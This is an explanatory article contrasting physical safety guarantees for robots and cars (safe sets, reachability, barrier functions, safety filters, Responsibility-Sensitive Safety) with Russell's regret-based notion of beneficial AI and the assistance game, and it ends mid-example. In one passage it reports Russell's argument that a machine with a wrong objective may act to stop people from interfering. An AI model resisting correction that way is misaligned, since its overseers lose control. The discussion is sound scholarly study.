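# Beneficial AI and safe AI: regret against a hidden human objective, or physical safety constraints

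## Two ways to say that a machine is safe

Beneficial AI and safe AI are two standards for judging machines that act on their own, such as driverless cars and household robots. Engineers usually use a physical standard, under which a machine is safe if it never enters a dangerous state, such as a collision, a fall or a loss of stability. In a second tradition, which owes most to the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, people judge a machine by how well it serves what a person really wants, which the machine cannot observe directly. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much worse the person fares than if the machine had done the best thing it could.

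Each standard has its own theorems and gaps in what it covers, and a machine can meet one standard while failing the other badly. Explaining how requires exact definitions of both, which share a few terms.

### States, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot's arm is, where the person stands, and which papers lie on the desk. An *action* is something the machine can do in that state. The world then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that determines what the machine does in each state.

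A *reward function* attaches a number to each state. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. If R is the reward function and γ a discount factor below 1, the value of π from a starting state s₀ is

V^π(s₀) = the average of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow when the machine acts on π. The starred V∗(s₀) is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same start. Value describes a whole course of behaviour, so a policy can have a high value and still contain one very bad moment.

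In most projects, a designer writes the reward function or an algorithm fits one to data. Either way, the function is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what the person wants. The person's true reward function is the *hidden objective*, θ, which she knows at least implicitly. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) calls a person's values explicit if she can write the function down, and implicit if she can only express them in ways such as saying which of two outcomes she prefers. The machine does not observe θ in either case, but it can have a *belief*, a probability distribution over the objectives that the person might hold, which it revises as evidence comes in.

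### Staying out of the unsafe set

According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), roboticists have traditionally used "safety" to mean physical safety: cars that do not collide, arms that do not drop what they hold, humanoids that do not fall, and factory robots that do not press too hard on the people beside them. In each case, there are physical states of the robot and its surroundings that must never occur, and these form the *unsafe set*. A policy is physically safe if it keeps the state outside the unsafe set at every step, under every disturbance that the engineer has assumed possible, such as a gust of wind or a slippery floor.

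This definition of safety gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't refer to a reward or purpose. A robot that is switched off satisfies it, provided the robot isn't a tripping hazard. Engineers can also specify the unsafe set in advance using measurable quantities such as distances, forces and angles. Sinha and colleagues credit this general and concise formalism with decades of progress in control theory, motion planning and reinforcement learning.

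A machine can be outside the unsafe set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. For example, a car heading for a wall three metres away at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. Engineers therefore work with the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the machine can stay out of the unsafe set for ever, given its controls and the assumed disturbances. They compute this set from a model of how the machine moves. They may then add a *safety filter*, which monitors the machine's actions and replaces any that would take it out of the safe set.

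Staying out of the unsafe set is a *constraint*, a condition that behaviour must meet however much reward the machine would gain by breaking it. Reinforcement learning also uses the term for weaker conditions. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at each time step, from cumulative ones, which limit a total or an average. A cumulative constraint suits an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. It is a poor substitute for an instantaneous constraint on contact with people, because a robot that keeps its average number of collisions below a limit can still occasionally hit somebody.

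### Regret against a hidden objective

The regret of a policy π under an objective θ is

V∗(θ) − V^π(θ).

Both terms start from the same state and use the same objective. V^π(θ) is the value to the person of what the machine does. V∗(θ) is the value to her of the best available policy, which a helper with the same body and in the same room would choose if it knew θ. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if the machine could not have served her better.

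A claim of "low regret" means very little unless it specifies what the machine is compared with. A household robot that does nothing has regret equal to the full value of the housework when compared with the best available policy, but no regret when compared with having no robot.

An invented example puts the two standards side by side. A robot has the job of tidying a room in which a person sits at a desk covered with papers. She has not told the robot that she needs the papers, but she does. The unsafe set contains the states in which the robot touches her. Four policies are available:

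| What the robot does | Value under θ | Regret against the best available policy | Touches the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies and keeps the papers | 10 | 0 | no |
| Tidies and shreds the papers | −20 | 30 | no |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 | no |
| Tidies, keeps the papers, grazes her arm | 8 | 2 | yes |

Three of these policies pass the physical standard, which does not rank them any further, and the one that grazes the arm fails. Ranked from lowest regret to highest, the policies are keeping the papers, grazing the arm, standing still, and shredding. So the robot that destroys her work passes the physical test despite having the highest regret, while the only robot that fails the test has the second-lowest regret.

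The grazing robot does well only because the example sets this person's dislike of a light touch at 2 points, so the example doesn't show that regret is the better measure of safety. If her dislike were 100 points, the policy would have a value of −90 and a regret of 100, far worse than the shredder. Regret can account for physical harm, but only with the weight that θ gives it, and the machine doesn't know that weight. An engineer who forbids all contact doesn't need to know it. A robot that only grazes a person under one set of conditions may also break her wrist under another.

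The physical standard can also cover the papers if someone adds "the papers are in the shredder" to the unsafe set. But someone has to think of adding it, and then of doing the same for the passport and the child's drawing. Sinha and colleagues call this kind of common-sense constraint semantic safety, and they consider it infeasible to list all the ones an all-purpose robot would need.

### When several objectives are possible

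Calculating regret as defined so far requires knowing θ. A machine that has only a belief about θ can instead average the regret over the objectives its belief allows, weighting each by its probability, or take the largest regret that any of those objectives would give.

Suppose that the robot allows for one other objective, with a probability of 90%, under which the papers are rubbish and the person wants them gone. Under that objective, shredding them is worth 10 points, tidying around them 6, tidying around them with a graze 4, and standing still 0. The robot also has a fifth policy, which is to ask her first, losing 1 point for the interruption, and then do as she says.

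| What the robot does | Regret if she needs the papers | Regret if they are rubbish | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies and keeps the papers | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Tidies and shreds the papers | 30 | 0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Stands still | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the papers, grazes her arm | 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last row, a robot that minimises average regret shreds the papers (3.0 against 3.6), and one that minimises worst-case regret keeps them (4 against 30). The shredding robot's true regret is still 30, because she does need the papers. Average regret under a belief measures how well the machine does *if the belief is right*, and this belief was a bad one.

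Minimising average regret is the same as maximising average value, because V∗(θ) does not depend on what the robot does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell accepts that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference when nothing more can be learned about what the person wants, so the designer could simply load the averaged objective into the machine. He argues that the uncertainty does matter when more evidence can arrive, and the last row shows why. Asking is best by both measures, but a machine with one fixed, averaged objective would assign no benefit to asking.

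Worst-case regret depends on which objectives the designer includes. If every conceivable objective is included, every policy will do terribly under at least one of them. Both figures also require a common scale across objectives. Multiplying every reward in one objective by ten makes its regrets ten times larger, although the preferences it describes stay the same. This doesn't matter when there is only one objective, but with several, the designer must first decide how much a point is worth in each.

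### A bound in every state

For a single objective, Brown and colleagues turn regret into a pass mark. They call a policy π *ε-value aligned* with a reward function R, in a given environment, if

V∗(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

with both values computed under R. If ε is zero the alignment is exact. In their setting R is the human's own reward function, which she may hold only implicitly, so the left-hand side is regret against the hidden objective, with the best policy from that state as the comparison.

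This standard is strict because it applies to "every state". A robot could tidy perfectly from its usual place by the door but start putting things into a running shredder if it were placed next to one. Its regret from the door is zero because it never goes near the shredder, but it still fails the definition for any small ε because its regret beside the shredder is large. That seems right, since people will sometimes pick the robot up and put it down somewhere else.

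A larger ε allows more behaviour. If we consider only the starting state of the tidying example, an ε of 5 admits the robot that keeps the papers and the one that grazes her arm, and an ε of 10 also admits the idle robot. So a robot can be ε-value aligned without being physically safe, as the one that grazes her arm is, while the idle and shredding robots are physically safe but not ε-value aligned for small ε.

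A robot can pass without sharing the person's reward function. Brown and colleagues show that a robot that acts optimally for its own reward function is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under that function is also optimal under the person's. One shared optimal policy is not enough. If the robot's reward function gives zero everywhere, it makes all policies equally good, including the person's favourite and the shredding, so the robot may do either.

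In machine learning, regret has a more familiar meaning, from the theory of online learning, that is easy to confuse with this one. A program that chooses which of several advertisements to show finds out after each choice whether the visitor clicked. Its regret after many rounds is the number of clicks it would have got by always showing the advertisement that turned out best, minus the number it got. The program sees its score as it goes, but the tidying robot gets no signal of −20 after it shreds the papers. At most the person comes back and swears, and the robot can learn from that only if its designers have given it some model of how swearing relates to what people want. If clicks are a bad proxy for the visitor's hidden objective, a program may also have very low regret in clicks and very high regret against that objective.

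### From Wiener to Russell

The worry behind the regret standard goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited as evidence checkers programs that could, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the people who wrote them. He argued that such machines escape their makers' control and work so fast that criticism may come long after it is useful. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt from making too many unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. The factory can cause this harm without any physical collision.

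His warning is conditional. If people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot efficiently interfere once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez see two research programmes in that sentence, one to keep the power to intervene and one to get the objective right, and they place most work on safe reinforcement learning in one or the other. Later writers tend to keep only the clause about purpose, as Russell does when he quotes the warning in his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*.

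Russell's own argument starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. The trouble, he says, is that outside artificial settings such as board games there is very little chance of writing the objective down completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a wrong one more effectively. It may even take steps to stop anybody from interfering. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence that AI took over from human beings. It is reasonable for people to pursue their own objectives. Machines ought to pursue *ours*, and since those are in us and not in the machines, the machines will necessarily be uncertain about them. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he put the alternative as three principles:

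1. The machine has one objective only, to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

A machine is "beneficial", in this usage, to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve the objectives of the people it serves. It is "provably beneficial" if a theorem proves this within a mathematical model, usually the *assistance game*, in which person and machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The slides add that this "isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI", meaning that benefit should be part of the field's definition rather than a precaution added afterwards.

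Russell interprets the third principle broadly, counting commands, permissions and even inaction as behaviour that carries evidence about preferences. He also acknowledges two difficulties. First, people act against their own preferences, so a machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational would conclude that she had wanted to lose. Second, preferences change, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. The second difficulty is more awkward for the definition of regret, because V∗(θ) − V^π(θ) has no settled meaning until someone specifies whose θ is meant, and at what time.

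### Wider meanings of the word

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in reinforcement learning alone: the agent performs consistently under varied conditions, it keeps to its constraints, its objective matches the true one, and people can intervene. Physical safety falls under the second meaning, and regret against a hidden objective under the third. Researchers who want consistent performance often calculate a worst case too, but usually over how the world might respond to an action, whereas worst-case regret is calculated over what the person might want. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez regard an emergency stop as mandatory in every real application, but do not think it makes an agent safe on its own. Their working definition requires all four properties at once, which is sensible as a checklist but leaves open what to do when two of them conflict.

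Safety engineers define safety more broadly than roboticists' usual practice suggests. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish guidance for the committees that draft safety standards. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines it as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and a note treats the two adjectives as synonyms. Harm includes damage to property, so the shredded papers count. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. This definition is much broader than a list of forbidden positions. The 2014 guide also advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no information, because readers take it as a promise of no risk. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

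Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as involving anything of value to the stakeholders. Its examples range from death and injury to loss of mission and customer satisfaction, and its sample hazards include a satellite that cannot collect its scientific data. By that definition, the idle robot may also have a safety problem if the household counts untidied rooms as a failed mission. Rising and Leveson (2018) also tie safety to stakeholders' objectives.

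The contrast between physical safety and regret therefore applies to common technical practice in robotics and control, but not to every meaning engineers give the word "safety". The methods still differ. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, secures safety by enforcing constraints on what a system does, and the handbook has stakeholders name the losses that concern them before the analysis begins, though they may revise the list later. An analyst using this approach could judge the shredding robot unsafe, as Russell would, but only if somebody had said the papers mattered.

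## Proofs that a machine stays inside a safe set

A proof of physical safety shows that a machine that starts in a safe state will stay out of the unsafe set forever. To build the proof, engineers define the unsafe set, model how the machine moves and how far reality may differ from the model, compute the safe set, and add a safety filter to keep the machine inside it.

### A car and an obstacle

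Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. The model has two variables, the gap g between the car and the obstacle and the car's speed v. The unsafe set contains every state in which g is less than zero, meaning the car has driven into the obstacle. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, so stopping takes v²/(2 × 6) metres. At 20 m/s that is 33.3 m, so the car can stop with 6.7 m to spare. The safe set therefore contains all states in which g is at least v²/12. A filter can let the planning software control the car until it reaches the edge of the safe set, and then brake fully.

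Now suppose that the computer needs half a second to notice the obstacle and react. The car covers another 10 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 43.3 m and has only 40. It hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. There was no mistake in the arithmetic of the first proof, but it assumed an instant reaction. Other assumptions matter just as much:

| Situation | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
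| Original model | 33.3 m | stops 6.7 m short |
| Reaction delay of 0.5 s | 43.3 m | hits at 6.3 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 50 m | hits at 8.9 m/s |
| Sensor error, obstacle really 32 m away | 33.3 m | hits at 4 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s, but car travelling at 19 m/s | 39.6 m | stops 0.4 m short |

Engineers deal with such errors by including them in the model as disturbances. In *The Safety Filter*, a review that brings the main methods into one framework, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write the next state as f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u the machine's action and d a disturbance from a set D. The disturbance can stand for wind, motor wear or a modelling error. A *robust* guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances that D allows. A larger D makes the guarantee hold in more circumstances but shrinks the safe set. If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 6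 m/s², a car at 20 m/s is in the safe set only when it is at least 50 m away.

### Computing the safe set

School algebra is enough to prove safety for a car on a straight line. For more complicated machines, engineers can use *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method that works backwards from the unsafe set. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between one player who controls the machine and tries to avoid the unsafe set, and another who controls the disturbances and tries to push the machine into it. All the states from which the second player can win form the "effective" unsafe set, and the remaining states are safe. In their aircraft example, two planes are in the unsafe set when they are less than five miles apart horizontally. The effective unsafe set also contains the states from which the other plane could force them that close,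 whatever the first pilot did.

The second player may see the first player's current move before choosing its own. The game allows this because the proof has to cover the worst possible wind for any course the machine takes, even though real wind does not respond to the machine's moves.

"Does the machine ever fail?" has a yes-or-no answer, which is awkward to compute. The method replaces it with a number, the smallest safety margin that the machine will ever have if both sides play as well as possible. If g(x) is the margin in state x, which for the car is simply the gap, then

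V_k(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here V_k is the margin that the machine can secure from step k onwards. For each action, the computer finds the worst disturbance, then picks the action whose worst result is best. It compares that result with the present margin, because a collision now still counts even if the gap is wide later. The calculation starts at the last step, where V is g, and runs backwards until the values stop changing. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more, and the maximising action is the best evasive move. For the braking car without a delay, V is g − v²/12, or 6.7 m in the starting state.

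This gives the largest possible safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and a trillion for a machine with six. Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six variables. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results that researchers obtained for a ten-variable model of a small drone by splitting the model into smaller parts. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on them come with no guarantee without a separate check.

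### Barrier functions

Engineers who already have a candidate for a safe set can avoid solving the game. They use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not falling at the edge. It would be too strict to forbid h from falling anywhere, since a car could then never reduce its safety margin. The modern condition is

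rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the edge quickly when it is far away, but must slow its approach as it gets nearer. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action meets this condition. Ames and colleagues give the main theorem: any controller that always chooses such an action, and whose choices vary smoothly enough with the state, keeps the machine in the set for ever. If noise or a small modelling error pushes the machine out, the same controller steers it back.

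The stopping margin h = g − v²/12 works for the car. The gap shrinks at rate v, so if the car's acceleration is a, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/6). With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition becomes

a ≤ 6(h/v − 1).

At 40 m and 20 m/s, h is 6.7 and the limit is −4, so the car must already be braking at 4 m/s² or harder. At 53.3 m or more, it could have held its speed. The reachability filter would do nothing at 40 m and brake fully at 33.3 m. Both filters prevent the crash, but passengers would probably prefer the barrier function's earlier, more gradual braking. To build barrier functions for other machines, Ames and colleagues similarly choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and set h to the smallest margin that would occur during it.

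At each instant, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the planner proposed. Ames and colleagues report an experiment in which a small wheeled robot, standing in for a car, stayed in its lane and kept a minimum time gap behind another robot. In a simulation, a two-legged robot crossed stepping stones where an error of a few centimetres would have made it fall.

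Finding h is the hard part. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods work only for restricted classes of machine and scale badly. The reachability value V is itself a valid barrier function if it is smooth enough, but engineers look for a barrier function to avoid computing V. The basic theorem also assumes a correct model of the machine's motion, although *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to models with errors.

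### What a perfect filter would do

Hsu and colleagues describe every safety filter as a monitor combined with a way of intervening, both backed by a fallback such as braking to a halt. An action is safe if it keeps the next state inside the largest safe set under every disturbance in D. An ideal filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Hsu and colleagues prove that a machine with this filter never fails if it starts in that set. They also prove that the best planner used with the filter performs as well as the best policy designed from the start to meet the safety condition, because the filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe.

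The ideal filter needs the largest safe set, which usually takes too much computation to find. *Model predictive shielding* needs only a smaller set of states known to be safe, such as standing still clear of obstacles. Before each action, the computer simulates taking it for one step and then switching to the fallback. If the simulated machine reaches one of the known safe states, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the machine uses the fallback, which the computer checked one step earlier. Each step therefore leaves the machine with a fallback that works, so by induction it stays safe forever. The basic method needs an exact model of the machine. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares model predictive shielding with two related methods and relates their differences to where each filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged.

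A filter that acts only at the last moment can be unpleasant to use. If the planner keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the filter switches on and off repeatedly and the machine jerks. Princeton University describes a filter for an AI co-pilot that nudges the person earlier and departs as little as possible from the person's intended action. People who tried it reported higher satisfaction than with the comparison filter and gave smoother control inputs.

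### Stability, invariance and expected cost

*Invariance*, which means staying in a set for ever, is different from stability. A system is stable, in the sense that control engineers usually want, if it returns to a chosen resting state after a disturbance. The standard proof, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, uses a function that resembles energy. It is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and always decreases as the system moves. Ames and colleagues compare the difference to one in computer science between safety properties, which require that bad things never happen, and liveness properties such as stability, which require that good things eventually happen. A drone that clips a wall while recovering from a gust, then returns to its hovering point, is stable but unsafe. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders around a room for ever without touching anything is safe but not stable,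 because it never settles.

Stability proofs can still help with safety, because the region where the Lyapunov function works is a safe set if every path in it avoids the unsafe set. Many machines need both stability and safety. When the two conflict, Ames and colleagues relax the stability condition and keep the barrier condition. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability guarantees to filters that otherwise only enforce constraints, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance system that has to follow a set path.

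Reinforcement learning researchers often use a much weaker guarantee, the *constrained Markov decision process*. The machine maximises its expected reward subject to

the average of c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + … ≤ a budget,

where c is a cost such as 1 for each collision. This is a cumulative constraint, so it limits the average and not any particular run. Leaving the discount factor aside, a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip allows a delivery robot to hit somebody on one trip in a hundred. A policy that does so has solved the problem correctly, even if it has the collisions on exactly the trips where they save the most time. A budget of zero would rule out collisions, but a program that estimates its average cost from a finite number of trials cannot confirm that the true average is zero.

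A *chance constraint* lies between the two and requires the machine to avoid the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be tolerable. They are more doubtful about driverless cars, because a car could fail every time in some rare situation and still look safe statistically.

### Why leave the objective out?

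The perfect-filter result is the main argument for the physical standard. An engineer can design the filter without knowing the task, so nobody has to learn anything about θ. In the tidying example, a filter that prevents contact with the person works equally well whether her papers are vital or rubbish, and it still works if she changes her mind. A robot that is badly wrong about her wishes can still shred the papers, but the filter prevents it from hitting her.

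The guarantee also covers planners that nobody fully understands. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) recommends filters for controllers learned from data, because those controllers often have no formal guarantees. Bansal and colleagues describe a drone that learned by trial and error without crashing, using a reachability filter, even though the safety analysis treated the drone as a single point.

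Engineers can also check a proof before they put the machine on the road. The alternative is to test it for a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours, and assume that the public would want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculate that demonstrating this by driving would take around 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, because a car that averages one per billion hours has a 37% chance of driving that long without one.

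A proof about the filter remains valid when the planner changes, but it doesn't replace testing. Someone still has to measure how well the brakes work in the wet and how often the sensors miss an obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that validating the sensing in their approach would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. That is far less than would otherwise be needed, provided the rest of their model is right.

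### Somebody has to write the unsafe set

The guarantee covers only the failures that somebody listed. Critics also complain that engineers who offer such proofs are promising absolute safety, which no machine can deliver. Hsu and colleagues reply that a proof instead gives the conditions under which a particular machine will avoid a particular class of failures. The car industry calls these conditions the *operational design domain*, which can include the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

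This answers the complaint about absolute safety well, but the objection about the list still holds. For a car on a motorway, the list is short and nearly everybody agrees on it, but Sinha and colleagues think nobody could complete it for an all-purpose household robot. Some researchers therefore learn unsafe sets from data, and *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes chatbot filters that would protect a person's critical needs. Both approaches require some of the learning about people that the physical standard had avoided.

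### Robots that freeze

A filter for a robot among people also needs an assumption about what those people might do. The most cautious assumption is that they might do anything physically possible. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at 2 m/s in any direction. In five seconds she could be anywhere in a circle of radius 10 m, and in a busy station the pedestrians' circles cover the whole floor. No route is provably clear, so the robot stays where it is. Trautman and Krause wrote about this *freezing robot problem* in 2010. Hsu and colleagues recall a version of it in early driverless cars, which would fail to merge onto a moderately busy highway and take the off-ramp instead.

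In the extreme case, a robot stays safe by never moving, and Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not want such a robot. They treat the safety filter as only half of the design. The other half is the planner, which pursues the robot's task, and the engineer should look for the largest safe set so that the planner has more options. But no theorem about the safe set guarantees that the robot will make progress. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a drone that cuts its motors falls.

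A least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the edge of the largest safe set, so it removes the caution that a crude filter adds, but not the caution that comes from D. If the engineer assumes that a pedestrian could be faster than the robot and determined to collide with it, the largest safe set may be empty, in which case even the ideal filter can't guarantee safety.

A better model of people can remedy that. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people will do as they like until an accident threatens, and will then take at least one action from a set of "backup actions", such as braking by some minimum amount. Before each move, the filter checks that the robot's own backup action would bring everyone safely to a stop, whichever of those actions the person chose. In simulated driving, the robot avoided accidents with both simulated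 people and real people at a keyboard, even when its planner ignored them. The robot could also cross a junction first when the other driver could make that safe by braking slightly. The guarantee no longer holds if a driver fails to take a backup action, for example because she is looking at her phone.

Robots can also learn how the people around them move. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the person. Their filter keeps the robot safe with a probability of at least 99.7%, provided the estimate of the model's errors is correct. As the robot learns more, its uncertainty shrinks and it can safely use more of the space. This kind of physical guarantee therefore requires the robot to learn to predict what people will do, though it doesn't need to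 know what they want.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Traffic has its own version of the problem. A car in the middle lane with other cars on every side cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, note that a car which had to avoid that situation would never leave the parking lot. They propose *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), under which a car must never cause an accident and must allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It turns the legal duty of care into mathematics through five rules:

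1. Keep far enough back to avoid running into the car in front.
2. Do not swerve into another car's path when its driver has no time to react.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule becomes a minimum gap:

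gap = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if that is negative.

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. With a stationary obstacle, no acceleration and a response time of half a second, the formula gives 43.3 m, as in the braking example. If the rear car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the danger appears, it gives 47 m.

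Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. They conclude that if every road user kept to all the rules and assumptions, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, and a way to transfer the proof to working code.

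The choice of B shows how much the proof depends on judgement. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with the other figures as in the braking example, a B of 8 m/s² gives a minimum gap of 18.3 m. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to assume the car in front could stop instantly and stay 43.3 m back, which would stop traffic from flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such figures. So although RSS ignores what the passenger wants, it includes a public decision about how much risk is worth taking to keep traffic moving.

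*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) includes a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be responsible for an accident, but accidents can still happen when other drivers break the rules. It also finds that once the model includes delays, the two cars can identify different moments as the start of the dangerous situation, and it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment. Inala and colleagues object that the 2017 paper formally defines acceptable behaviour only for a limited number of situations, such as changing lanes, and that designers would find it hard to do so for every situation a robot might meet.

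## Proofs about a machine that knows it does not know the objective

A safety filter works without any information about what the person wants, whereas theorists who work with regret model those wishes as an unknown quantity that the machine can learn about. Their main model is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it under the name CIRL, short for the paper's title.

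### The assistance game

In ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches a person, assumes she is acting more or less optimally, and infers the reward function that would explain her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this to align a robot. A robot that adopted the reward function of somebody who makes coffee every morning would start seeking coffee for itself. Also, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, does not teach the robot very well. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is always the person's reward, and each player knows the other is there.

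The game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states, A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after each pair of actions. Θ is the set of objectives the human might have. R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward both players receive if the true objective is θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and objectives, and γ is the discount factor.

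The game begins with a random draw from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step they see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot does not observe the reward they share, so its evidence about θ comes from the person's behaviour. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of each objective is proportional to the old probability times the chance that a person with that objective would have acted as she did. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both.

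Cooperative games with private information are usually extremely hard to solve because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In this game, the only private information is θ, which the person knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker. That decision-maker is a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the person instructions such as "if you prefer staples, do this; if you prefer paperclips, do that". The hidden state in the coordinator's problem consists of the world state and θ, so it has |S| × |Θ| possible values. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the game's history only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

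An optimal pair maximises average value under P₀ and therefore minimises average regret, but the theorem doesn't limit the regret under any particular objective. If P₀ gives the true objective a probability of zero, nothing the person does can raise that probability. The single-agent problem can still be very hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that such agreement is infeasible in practice.

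### Paperclips and staples

A simpler version of the game has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and learns nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that during deployment the robot should maximise the mean reward function under its belief. This formalises Russell's concession that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference once no more evidence can arrive.

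In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. To her, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is her objective and lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, which are worth 90(1 − θ), 90θ and 50. A robot that knew θ would make only staples if θ was below 4/9, only paperclips if it was above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

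Suppose the robot starts with a uniform belief about θ and observes nothing. Its mean θ is ½, so 90 of one item has an expected value of 45. The robot therefore makes the mixture, which is worth 50. A robot that knew θ would average 67.8, so the expected regret is 17.8.

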